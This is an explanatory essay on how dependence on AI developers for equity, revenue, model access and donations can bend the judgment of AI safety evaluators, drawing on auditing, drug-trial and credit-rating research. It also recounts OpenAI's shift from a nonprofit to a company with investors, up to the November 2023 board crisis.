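# How Equity, Revenue, Model Access and Donors Can Bend the Judgment of AI Safety Organizations

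## What incentive drift is and how dependence causes it

Incentive drift is a gradual shift in an organization's judgments or commitments towards what its sources of money or access favour, without a matching change in the evidence. It matters in AI safety because many organizations that judge how dangerous AI is rely on the AI industry for income, their staff's wealth or access to the models they study. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable AI models. A safety-motivated institution is an organization that says it exists, or does much of its work, to reduce serious risks from AI. These institutions include some developers, many third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims), research charities and several government institutes.

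An organization can drift without acting in bad faith, and the opinion it drifts into may be correct. The problem is that its opinion followed the money or the access, and would have done so even if the facts had been different. Drift is hard to detect from outside because organizations also change their minds when they learn something new.

### Four kinds of dependence

Equity dependence exists when the people who judge a risk own shares whose value their judgment can affect. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives the everyday example of physicians who refer patients to clinics and pharmacies in which they have a stake. These physicians may sincerely think the clinics are excellent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts on the most advanced models hold equity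 in the companies that build them. It would bar only lead auditors from direct holdings in the company under audit and let the rest of the team disclose theirs instead, which suggests that few experts have no stake at all.

An organization has revenue dependence when it needs sales, investment or fees to keep operating. Accountancy is the standard example. American law requires a listed company to pay outside accountants to check its books, so the company hires, pays and sometimes fires the people who are supposed to check it on behalf of others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's troubles to this arrangement.

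An organization has access dependence when it can work only if a developer chooses to give it models or information, even if no money changes hands. A motoring journalist who reviews cars before they go on sale similarly depends on the manufacturer to lend one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that evaluators need both access to the leading models and the developers' permission to test them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for such work and that company policies often discouraged it. Financial auditors have less of this problem, since a listed company must be audited by someone, while AI evaluators mostly work by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that American securities rules define the financial, employment and business relationships that impair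 an auditor's independence. Access is not on that list, presumably because the audit is mandatory.

Donor dependence means an organization needs gifts from people or funds with ties to a developer. Foreign policy think tanks are in a similar position. According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*, the leading American ones received $1.5 billion from the US government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors, and over a third of them disclose nothing about their donors.

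These dependences overlap, since an evaluator that takes a developer's fees usually needs access to its models too. Revenue, access and gifts affect whether an organization survives, but equity belongs to individuals. Everyone who judges risk at an organization can therefore stand to gain or lose money from their conclusions, even when the organization itself is secure.

### Resource dependence

The oldest account of how such needs shape an organization comes from sociology. In 1962 Richard Emerson defined power through need. In the summary by Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, one party has power over another when it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. Power and dependence are then the same quantity seen from opposite ends, which Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of university course notes, writes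 as

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

where $P_{BA}$ is the power of B over A and $D_{AB}$ the dependence of A on B. The relation can run both ways. A developer may want the credibility that a respected evaluator lends it, so what matters is the difference, $D_{AB} - D_{BA}$.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the idea to whole organizations. They argued that one organization's dependence on another rests on how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives exist. Every organization needs electricity, as Jaquette remarks, but the electric company has little discretion because it cannot simply refuse to sell. Importance combines magnitude, which is the resource's share of everything the organization takes in or puts out, and criticality, which is whether the organization could go on without it. Nienhüser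 (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource can be a very small part of total costs and still be critical.

An evaluator can depend heavily on a developer for access to an unreleased AI model, even though that access may be free and so never appear in the evaluator's accounts. The evaluator can't run its test without the model, the developer can refuse access, and nobody else can supply it. Turning down every fee addresses the magnitude of the dependence but leaves its criticality unchanged. A foundation that is one of ten funders has much less power over the evaluator.

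A dependent organization can comply with its supplier's demands, pretend to comply, look for another supplier, or try to gain some control over the one it has. Nienhüser infers from the theory that giving in once invites the next demand, because outsiders judge their chance of success by their past success. The organization can also offer the supplier a seat on its board, which Davis and Cobb describe as trading sovereignty for support. Over the longer run, outside power affects who leads the organization. Pfeffer and Salancik name executive succession as the mechanism of external control, because those who hold power use it to install people who will maintain that power.

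*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011. The vast majority cited it only in passing, when mentioning "power" or "the environment". Where researchers had derived hypotheses from the theory about mergers, alliances and boards, the results largely supported them. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the original data, which consisted of correlations between whole industries and may not hold for individual firms. In that data, competitors appear to share directors, which American law has forbidden since 1914, probably because the industry categories were very broad. Most of this research also concerns what organizations do rather than whether dependence changes what their members believe, which is the more important question for AI safety.

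Wry and colleagues also point out that suppliers disagree with each other and no organization can satisfy them all, a part of the theory that most of its users neglect. This only partly protects an evaluator whose clients are four rival developers. No single developer can easily steer it on questions where the rivals want different answers, but the four exert pressure like a single client when they all want the same answer, for instance on whether outside tests should be able to delay a release.

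### Moral seduction

Emerson linked behaviour to belief through what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. Jaquette interprets this as people telling themselves it isn't so bad to do what the more powerful party wants. This eases their discomfort but leaves the imbalance of power unchanged.

Moore and colleagues give a much fuller account, using American auditors before the collapse of Enron and WorldCom as their main case. They use the term "moral seduction" for the slow, mostly unconscious distortion of professional judgment by a conflict of interest. It starts with selective perception. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and scrutinize more closely any evidence against it that they can't ignore. Reviewing someone else's work makes the problem worse, because people approve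 a biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves. Auditors are in this position because they only judge figures their client has prepared, and so is an outside reviewer who reads a developer's own safety report.

Earlier decisions then begin to influence later ones. Moore and colleagues imagine four successive audits. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice that is barely within the rules. In the second, the client breaks the rules slightly, and the auditor overlooks it to avoid having to explain the previous year's leniency. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are jointly hiding what they did in earlier years. At each step, objecting would immediately reduce the auditor's income and standing, while staying silent carries only a hard-to-gauge chance of disgrace later. People tend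 to take that risk. The sequence is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and nobody has documented it year by year.

If the bias is unconscious, a search for culprits will find little. In hearings in 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. Lobbyists for the accounting firms replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that no memo could reveal corrupt intent if there was none. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) supports this with experiments in which people's private judgments matched their slanted public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

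There are serious objections. People with a vested interest are often those with the most expertise, and Moore and colleagues accept that eliminating all conflicts of interest would be prohibitively expensive. Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before any reform. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that inaction was the greater risk and that the industry had exploited such arguments. That may be right as policy, but it doesn't answer the request for data. The theory also predicts that biased auditors will sincerely deny bias and leave no incriminating memos, but unbiased auditors would leave the same record. Telling them apart requires comparing the judgments of people who have the stake with those of people who don't.

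### Selection

Moral seduction requires somebody's opinion to move. A selection effect does not: the organization's overall view changes because of who joins, leaves or gets funding. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the general form in 1987. As Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarize him, organizations attract people who resemble those already there, choose similar people from among the applicants, and lose the misfits. (Tests of the model have had mixed results, at least for personality.)

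A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Take a team of 100 in which half are worried about the risks of its product. Each year 30% of the worried leave and 10% of the others, and half of all new hires are worried. In the first year 15 worried people and 5 others go. The team hires 20 replacements, 10 of them worried, and ends the year with 35 + 10 = 45 worried members. In general, if $w$ is this year's worried share, next year's is

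$$w' = 0.7w + 0.5\,[\,0.3w + 0.1(1-w)\,] = 0.8w + 0.05$$

where the square bracket counts the vacancies. The share goes 50%, 45%, 41%, 37.8%, and tends to 25%, the value at which $w' = w$. Nobody has changed their mind.

Hiring in this example is even-handed, but the worried share of the team still falls. To stay at 50%, the team would have to replace the 15 worried members who left with 15 new ones, so three quarters of its hires would need to be worried. If the team instead gets a reputation for optimism and the worried share of new hires falls to 40%, the worried share of the team drops to about 18% in the long run.

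When worried employees leave faster than others, the effect on the company's mix of staff is the same whatever their reasons, but the reasons determine whether this is incentive drift. Dependence drives the change if they leave because they keep losing arguments about releases that the company needs for its income, but not if they leave because new evidence has made their worry look less reasonable to colleagues and they find the place dull. Departure rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so one also needs to know what the leavers were arguing about.

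Donors can produce the same pattern across a whole field, with organizations losing grants instead of people resigning. A donor who sincerely backs the groups whose approach seems sensible will shift the field's average opinion even if no grantee changes what it writes.

### Self-censorship and the choice of questions

Some people keep their opinion but stop voicing it. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, studied this in nuclear weapons policy, where many think tanks take money from nuclear defence contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They interviewed grant managers and current and former staff. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2023), they found that outright censorship was rare, though one former employee described a research project that the think tank cancelled at a major funder's request. They also found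 self-censorship and what they call perspective filtering, in which funding affects which views get a hearing in the first place. Such interviews can show that these things happen but not how often, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

Self-censorship to protect a relationship fits access dependence especially well, because a developer can withdraw access quickly and without giving a reason. The direct evidence for AI is thin and partly hearsay; a reader's comment under the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* refers to the post's example of evaluation staff who feared losing their connection to a company's models if they spoke out. Unlike moral seduction, self-censorship leaves the person's private judgment intact at first, so it may come out later, when the person changes jobs. But someone who has kept quiet for years has a strong incentive to decide that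 there was little to say, which is another case of Emerson's cost reduction.

An organization can also bias its conclusions through its choice of questions, even if it answers each one honestly. Suppose an evaluator can study either whether a model helps novices make weapons or whether the developer's own managers overrule its safety staff. Funders and developers will find the first easier to support. If the evaluator publishes ten careful reports on the first question and none on the second, the public gets a skewed picture, even though reviewers will find no error in the reports. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public gets to read and how to interpret the results. They work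 at evaluation organizations, so they have an interest in who gets this work and on what terms. Pressure over which questions to study can also come from inside the organization. Nienhüser notes that in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, the department that brings in the critical resource gains power and then tries to influence what information the organization looks for.

### Three lookalikes

Learning from evidence is the most important alternative explanation to incentive drift, and often the correct one. An organization that once feared some capability may test for it, find it harmless and relax its rules. The change pleases its funders, but their interests didn't cause it.

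A deliberate strategic compromise also differs from incentive drift. Leaders knowingly give something up, such as the right to publish without the developer's review, because they think the access is worth more than what they lose. Their view of the risk does not change. The compromise may be wise or foolish, and the leaders can usually state its terms. But it can also start a drift like the auditor's over four years, in which a concession that leaders made knowingly becomes a position that everyone in the organization has to defend.

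Deception from the start is not drift, because the public commitment never matched the private intention. Pfeffer and Salancik's list of tactics includes the illusion of compliance, which can cover this case. Moore and colleagues think intentional corruption is probably the exception among auditors, but it would be rash to assume the same of every founder of an AI company. The best evidence of such deception is private papers that date from the time of the promise and contradict it.

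### The tests for drift

Four questions separate these possibilities as far as the public record allows, and they apply to every case alike.

1. Did a commitment loosen, a judgment change or a disclosure fail?
2. Did the change favour the source of money or access?
3. Did the organization give new evidence for it?
4. Did comparable organizations without the dependence change too?

The three events in the opening question are worth distinguishing because they point to different causes. If an organization loosens a commitment but its view of the risk hasn't changed, that looks like compromise. If its judgment has changed, the cause could be learning or moral seduction. If it doesn't tell its readers about a tie or a finding that bears on its verdict, the cause may be self-censorship or deliberate concealment.

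The direction of a single change proves little, since even random changes would favour the source about half the time. Detecting drift requires looking at all of an organization's changes, including those that cost it money. A structural warning also helps. This is a dated statement, made before the outcome, that a named feature of the organization would bend its judgment. A critic who names the feature only afterwards can pick one that fits the outcome.

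An organization can nearly always cite some new evidence. Moore and colleagues note that people justify self-serving decisions with whichever arguments favour them, without noticing that they are being selective. The evidence counts for more if it came before the decision and would persuade someone with nothing at stake. It counts for most if the organization had said in advance what would change its mind.

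Comparison with independent organizations is in principle the strongest test, but it is also the hardest to run. Nuclear policy has such organizations. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, describe their own research programme in Paris, which refuses money from stakeholders. In AI, an organization that depends on no developer usually has less access to the unreleased models and internal records under dispute. When it disagrees with an evaluator that has access, the evaluator's incentives may be the cause, or the evaluator may have seen something the other organization has not.

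## Measured effects of payment on auditors, drug trials and credit ratings

Nobody has assigned AI evaluators their clients or funding at random, so the AI cases can't show how much dependence alone changes an assessment. Researchers in older fields have compared assessors who have a stake with those who don't, and a group of economists did so through an experiment in a working market in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

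In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. The regulator, the auditors and the plants still agreed in conversation that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the full work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

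Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
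- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

The remaining plants kept the usual system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

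The difference is clearest for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The table gives the share of readings just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the re-checks showed no such cluster. If plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law requires, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the cluster would have appeared in the re-checks too. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who was only being lenient would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so many auditors seem to have simply written down a safe number.

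To measure the effect across all pollutants, Duflo and colleagues paired each audit reading with the re-check of the same pollutant at the same plant and fitted

$$C = \beta_1 (A \times T) + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 T + \alpha_r + \varepsilon$$

where $C$ is 1 if a reading is within the limit, $A$ is 1 if it comes from an auditor, $T$ is 1 if the plant is in the reformed group, $\alpha_r$ allows for differences between the two regions and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much more often auditors reported compliance than the re-checks did under the usual system, and it came to 28.8 percentage points. The reform changed that excess by $\beta_1$, which was −23.4 points. That leaves 5.4 points, so false reports of compliance fell by 81%.

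The difference probably doesn't arise because more honest firms chose to join the reformed scheme, since it also appears within firms that worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms active in the second year). Within the same firm, readings at reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings at ordinary plants, slightly more than the 15-point gap across all firms. The effect on the distance between audit and re-check levels is weaker within firms, at 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.21, and could be due to chance.

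A firm that reports accurately at one plant and invents figures at another in the same season probably knows what it is doing. The Gujarat results are therefore good evidence that assessors respond to who pays them and who checks their work, but they offer little support for moral seduction, in which the bias is unconscious.

Six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Some of the estimate rests on extremely high readings at a few plants under ordinary audits, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator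 threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

Because the experiment tested the four parts as a package, it can't isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, although its timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because re-checks achieve little while a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor its next contract, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the client's money is enough to remove the bias, since the reform also added money and supervision.

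### Industry money in drug trials

Medicine has far more data on the effects of payment than the Gujarat experiment produced, but no comparable experiment. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers together covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

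The review reports risk ratios, meaning the probability of an outcome in sponsored studies divided by its probability in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Quality of evidence, as graded by Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on efficacy favours the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusion favours it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
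| Result on harms favours it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean about two thirds of sponsored studies did. The figure for harms comes from four papers and is compatible with no effect or an effect in either direction.

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomized patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies were more likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). A similar gap between findings and conclusions appears in animal research on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in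 studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Comparisons of company-funded drug trials with other trials can overstate the effect of funding, because companies may sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, or test them against weak competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that companies do both, and controlled for this by looking only at cases in which different funders had tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

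Across her whole sample of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial (0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). The effect was larger for drugs with bigger markets. It was also larger when she compared only industry trials, as one would expect if rival companies push results in opposite directions.

Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and when Oostrom added the unpublished trials, most of the gap disappeared. She found no sign, in the features she could observe, that sponsors had chosen doses, durations or patients to suit their drugs. Sponsorship also mattered less after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other norms of openness were changing in the same years.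 The published literature could therefore be misleading even if every trial in it were honest and competent, and a checklist applied to one study at a time would not detect this.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year lag as a natural experiment, comparing S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, but no different afterwards. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which saved issuers roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest.

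A general improvement in the bond market can't explain S&P's higher ratings, since it would have lifted Moody's ratings too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where Jiang and colleagues expected a greater conflict of interest, either because the issuer would pay higher fees or because its weaker credit gave it more to gain from a better grade.

But the higher ratings may also be more accurate, if S&P had been too harsh when it had less information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and argues that a contract with the issuer helps confidential information reach the agency. It reports that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

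The two studies could both be right, since an agency could learn more from its clients and still shade its opinion for the most valuable ones. Better information may explain why ratings rose most for weak borrowers, where private knowledge matters most, but it explains the link with fees less easily. One way around this problem is to compare people inside one agency. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on the ratings of complex debt securities, which found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged more accurately than the ratings team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

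Equity, like fees, seems to affect ratings. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it for a decade. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when the issuer was a company in which these two investors also had important holdings. The gap grew with the size and duration of the holding, and they could not attribute it to Moody's having more information. This is evidence about pressure from the agency's owners, so it doesn't show how analysts behave when their own savings are at stake.

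### Rewards for accuracy, and disclosure

Laboratory experiments are less realistic, but they can isolate the psychology. In valuation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people's private judgments remained biased towards the party their role tied them to, even when the experimenters rewarded objectivity. This suggests that people could not turn the bias off at will.

This seems at odds with Gujarat, where paying auditors for accuracy appeared to help, but the tasks differ. A pollution auditor reads a number off an instrument and can report it truthfully if he chooses to. A valuation requires judgment at every step, so even someone who sincerely tries to be accurate may weigh the evidence unevenly. Much of AI evaluation involves both kinds of task. Counting how often a model completes a task is like reading the instrument, while deciding whether that result means the model is safe to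 release is closer to a valuation.

Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular remedy for conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this interest, they inflated their advice further, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to make up for the change. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The participants were strangers in a brief game with no reputation to lose, so the result doesn't show that professional disclosure generally backfires. But a statement of interests at the end of a report can't be counted as a correction, because the reader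 still has to guess how large the bias is.

### Null results and the case for reputation

Some studies have looked for the influence of fees and not found it. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client for consulting and how willing they were to warn that the company might fail. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs what an auditor gains by giving in.

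This finding is evidence against the view that money always bends judgment, but it covers less than it seems to. A warning that a company may fail is conspicuous, and bankruptcy soon exposes an auditor who should have given one. Smaller concessions over how to count revenue rarely come to light. The study also compared auditors who depended more on a client with auditors who depended less, but clients paid all of them for the audit itself. If that shared dependence has an effect, this comparison would not detect it.

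Concern for their reputation may keep paid assessors honest, because a client gains nothing by paying for an opinion that nobody believes. Duflo and colleagues think this works best where there are few assessors, since each has a name to protect, and they report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They add that in the United States, very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without a regulator. Credit rating is the clearest example. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 crisis, banks that could not get the top grade for a package of mortgages from one agency went to another. The agencies' reputations suffered only after investors had relied on the grades.

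### Applying the findings to AI evaluators

These results are a better guide to the direction of payment's effect on AI evaluators than to its size. In Gujarat, the going price of an audit did not cover the cost of the work, and customers wanted a certificate rather than information. Many AI evaluators employ people who took the job because they worry about the technology, and they publish methods that outsiders can criticize. The excess of roughly 29% in Gujarat is therefore no basis for estimating how many of their findings are false.

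The findings on selective publication probably apply best to AI safety, because selective publication does not require a dishonest evaluator. If a developer can decide which outside tests are published, or which evaluators it invites back, the public record will favour the developer even when each test is sound. Readers can then learn little from the number of favourable reports unless they also know how many tests took place.

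The Gujarat design doesn't solve the problem of getting access to AI developers. The law already obliged plants to have an audit, so the researchers only had to change who chose and paid the auditor. Even so, about 30% of plants in both groups filed no report in a typical year. An AI developer can usually decline to be evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have reportedly withheld details of their models from evaluators and set them very short deadlines. A central fund would not prevent either practice, so proposals to copy the Gujarat scheme for AI need a right of access for evaluators as well as a pool of money. The dispute over S&P points to another problem, which is that a developer may tell an evaluator it pays things that it doesn't tell an independent one. If the paid evaluator's verdict is more reassuring, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause is bias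 or better information.

AI evaluations are also harder to re-check than pollution audits. Two teams with the same equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers, and there is a legal limit to compare them with. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure a model's capacity to help with a weapon, or on how much of it is acceptable. Credit ratings are tested later, when borrowers default. An evaluator who judges that a model poses little risk of catastrophe may be wrong for years without anything happening to show it, so concern for reputation is also a weaker check on evaluators.

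The number of auditors and clients also matters. In its first year the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so a firm that annoyed one client could find others. An evaluator of the most advanced AI models has only a few possible clients and could lose much of its work if one of them left. Developers also have few evaluators to choose from. Perhaps two or three organizations can run a given test, which makes assigning them at random nearly meaningless.

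## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory to a company with investors

OpenAI is one of the few clients an evaluator could lose, and it also depends on outside money. It began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations, and it now has investors, hundreds of millions of customers and a draft filing for a stock-market listing. Its founders explained when they started it why they wanted to avoid financial obligations, so readers can compare its later decisions with that reasoning.

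### The founding promises

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that they could concentrate better on doing good because their research was "free from financial obligations". Donors including Amazon Web Services and the co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, of which the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

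The text on OpenAI's website has changed since then. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted its statement that week that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The current version ends with "as possible", without the word "safely". The change doesn't obviously benefit any investor, but it is a reason to check old promises against copies made at the time.

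OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it as a turn towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and in the same sentence promised to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

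### The argument from computing power

Eleven months later OpenAI created a company that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. The argument also relied on the Charter's claim that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anyone who accepts these claims will see refusing investors as giving up on the mission.

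The founders do seem to have learned something about cost, since the evidence for the claim came before the decision. In May 2018 OpenAI's researchers had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months. Donations had also fallen far short of the $1 billion. OpenAI later put the total it raised as a nonprofit at roughly $135 million, of which Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

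The weaker premise is that OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself. The price of computing has no bearing on whether that was necessary. A laboratory that could no longer afford to build such systems could have studied the safety of other developers' models, or looked early for another project to assist under its Charter. The people who rejected these options had careers that depended on the decision, and under the new structure they would also hold shares.

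### Capped profits

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a partnership under the nonprofit's control. It limited what investors and employees could earn and promised everything above the limit to the nonprofit. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment. If someone invested $I$ and their stake would otherwise have paid $V$, they received

$$\min(V,\ 100I)$$

and the nonprofit got the rest. An investment of $10 million could thus earn up to $1 billion. Until it reached that point, the investor had the same interest in profit as any other shareholder. The cap therefore governed how to divide an enormous success and did little to reduce commercial pressure on the way there.

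OpenAI also had investors and employees sign agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The board at the time had three employees and five outsiders. One of the outsiders was Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, which had given OpenAI a grant in 2017.

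These rules addressed directors' dependence on equity but made staff dependent on it. OpenAI wanted to offer "startup-like equity" to attract employees, and its staff of roughly 100 included people working on safety and policy. This gave the people who judged OpenAI's risks a financial stake in its growth, less than a year after the company had promised to minimize employees' conflicts of interest.

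### Microsoft and the first products

In March 2019 OpenAI still said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became its exclusive cloud provider. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models, explaining that commercial products were one way to secure enough funding for its mission.

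ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and gained over 100 million users within two months. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment, which the press reported as $10 billion. Because Microsoft supplied both money and computing power, its support was now, in Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, both a large share of OpenAI's resources and critical to its work.

OpenAI had abandoned its plan to postpone products until after AGI, a change that favoured its sources of money. It explained publicly that training cost more than donors would pay, which was true. This was a reason OpenAI needed more money, but it was not evidence that selling AI systems early was safer than the founders had believed. The change looks like a deliberate compromise, and it left the company needing customers as well as investors.

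### The board crisis of November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. The board could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

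*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly the decision was reversed. By the next day, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that the two would lead a new laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and rejoined the board later.

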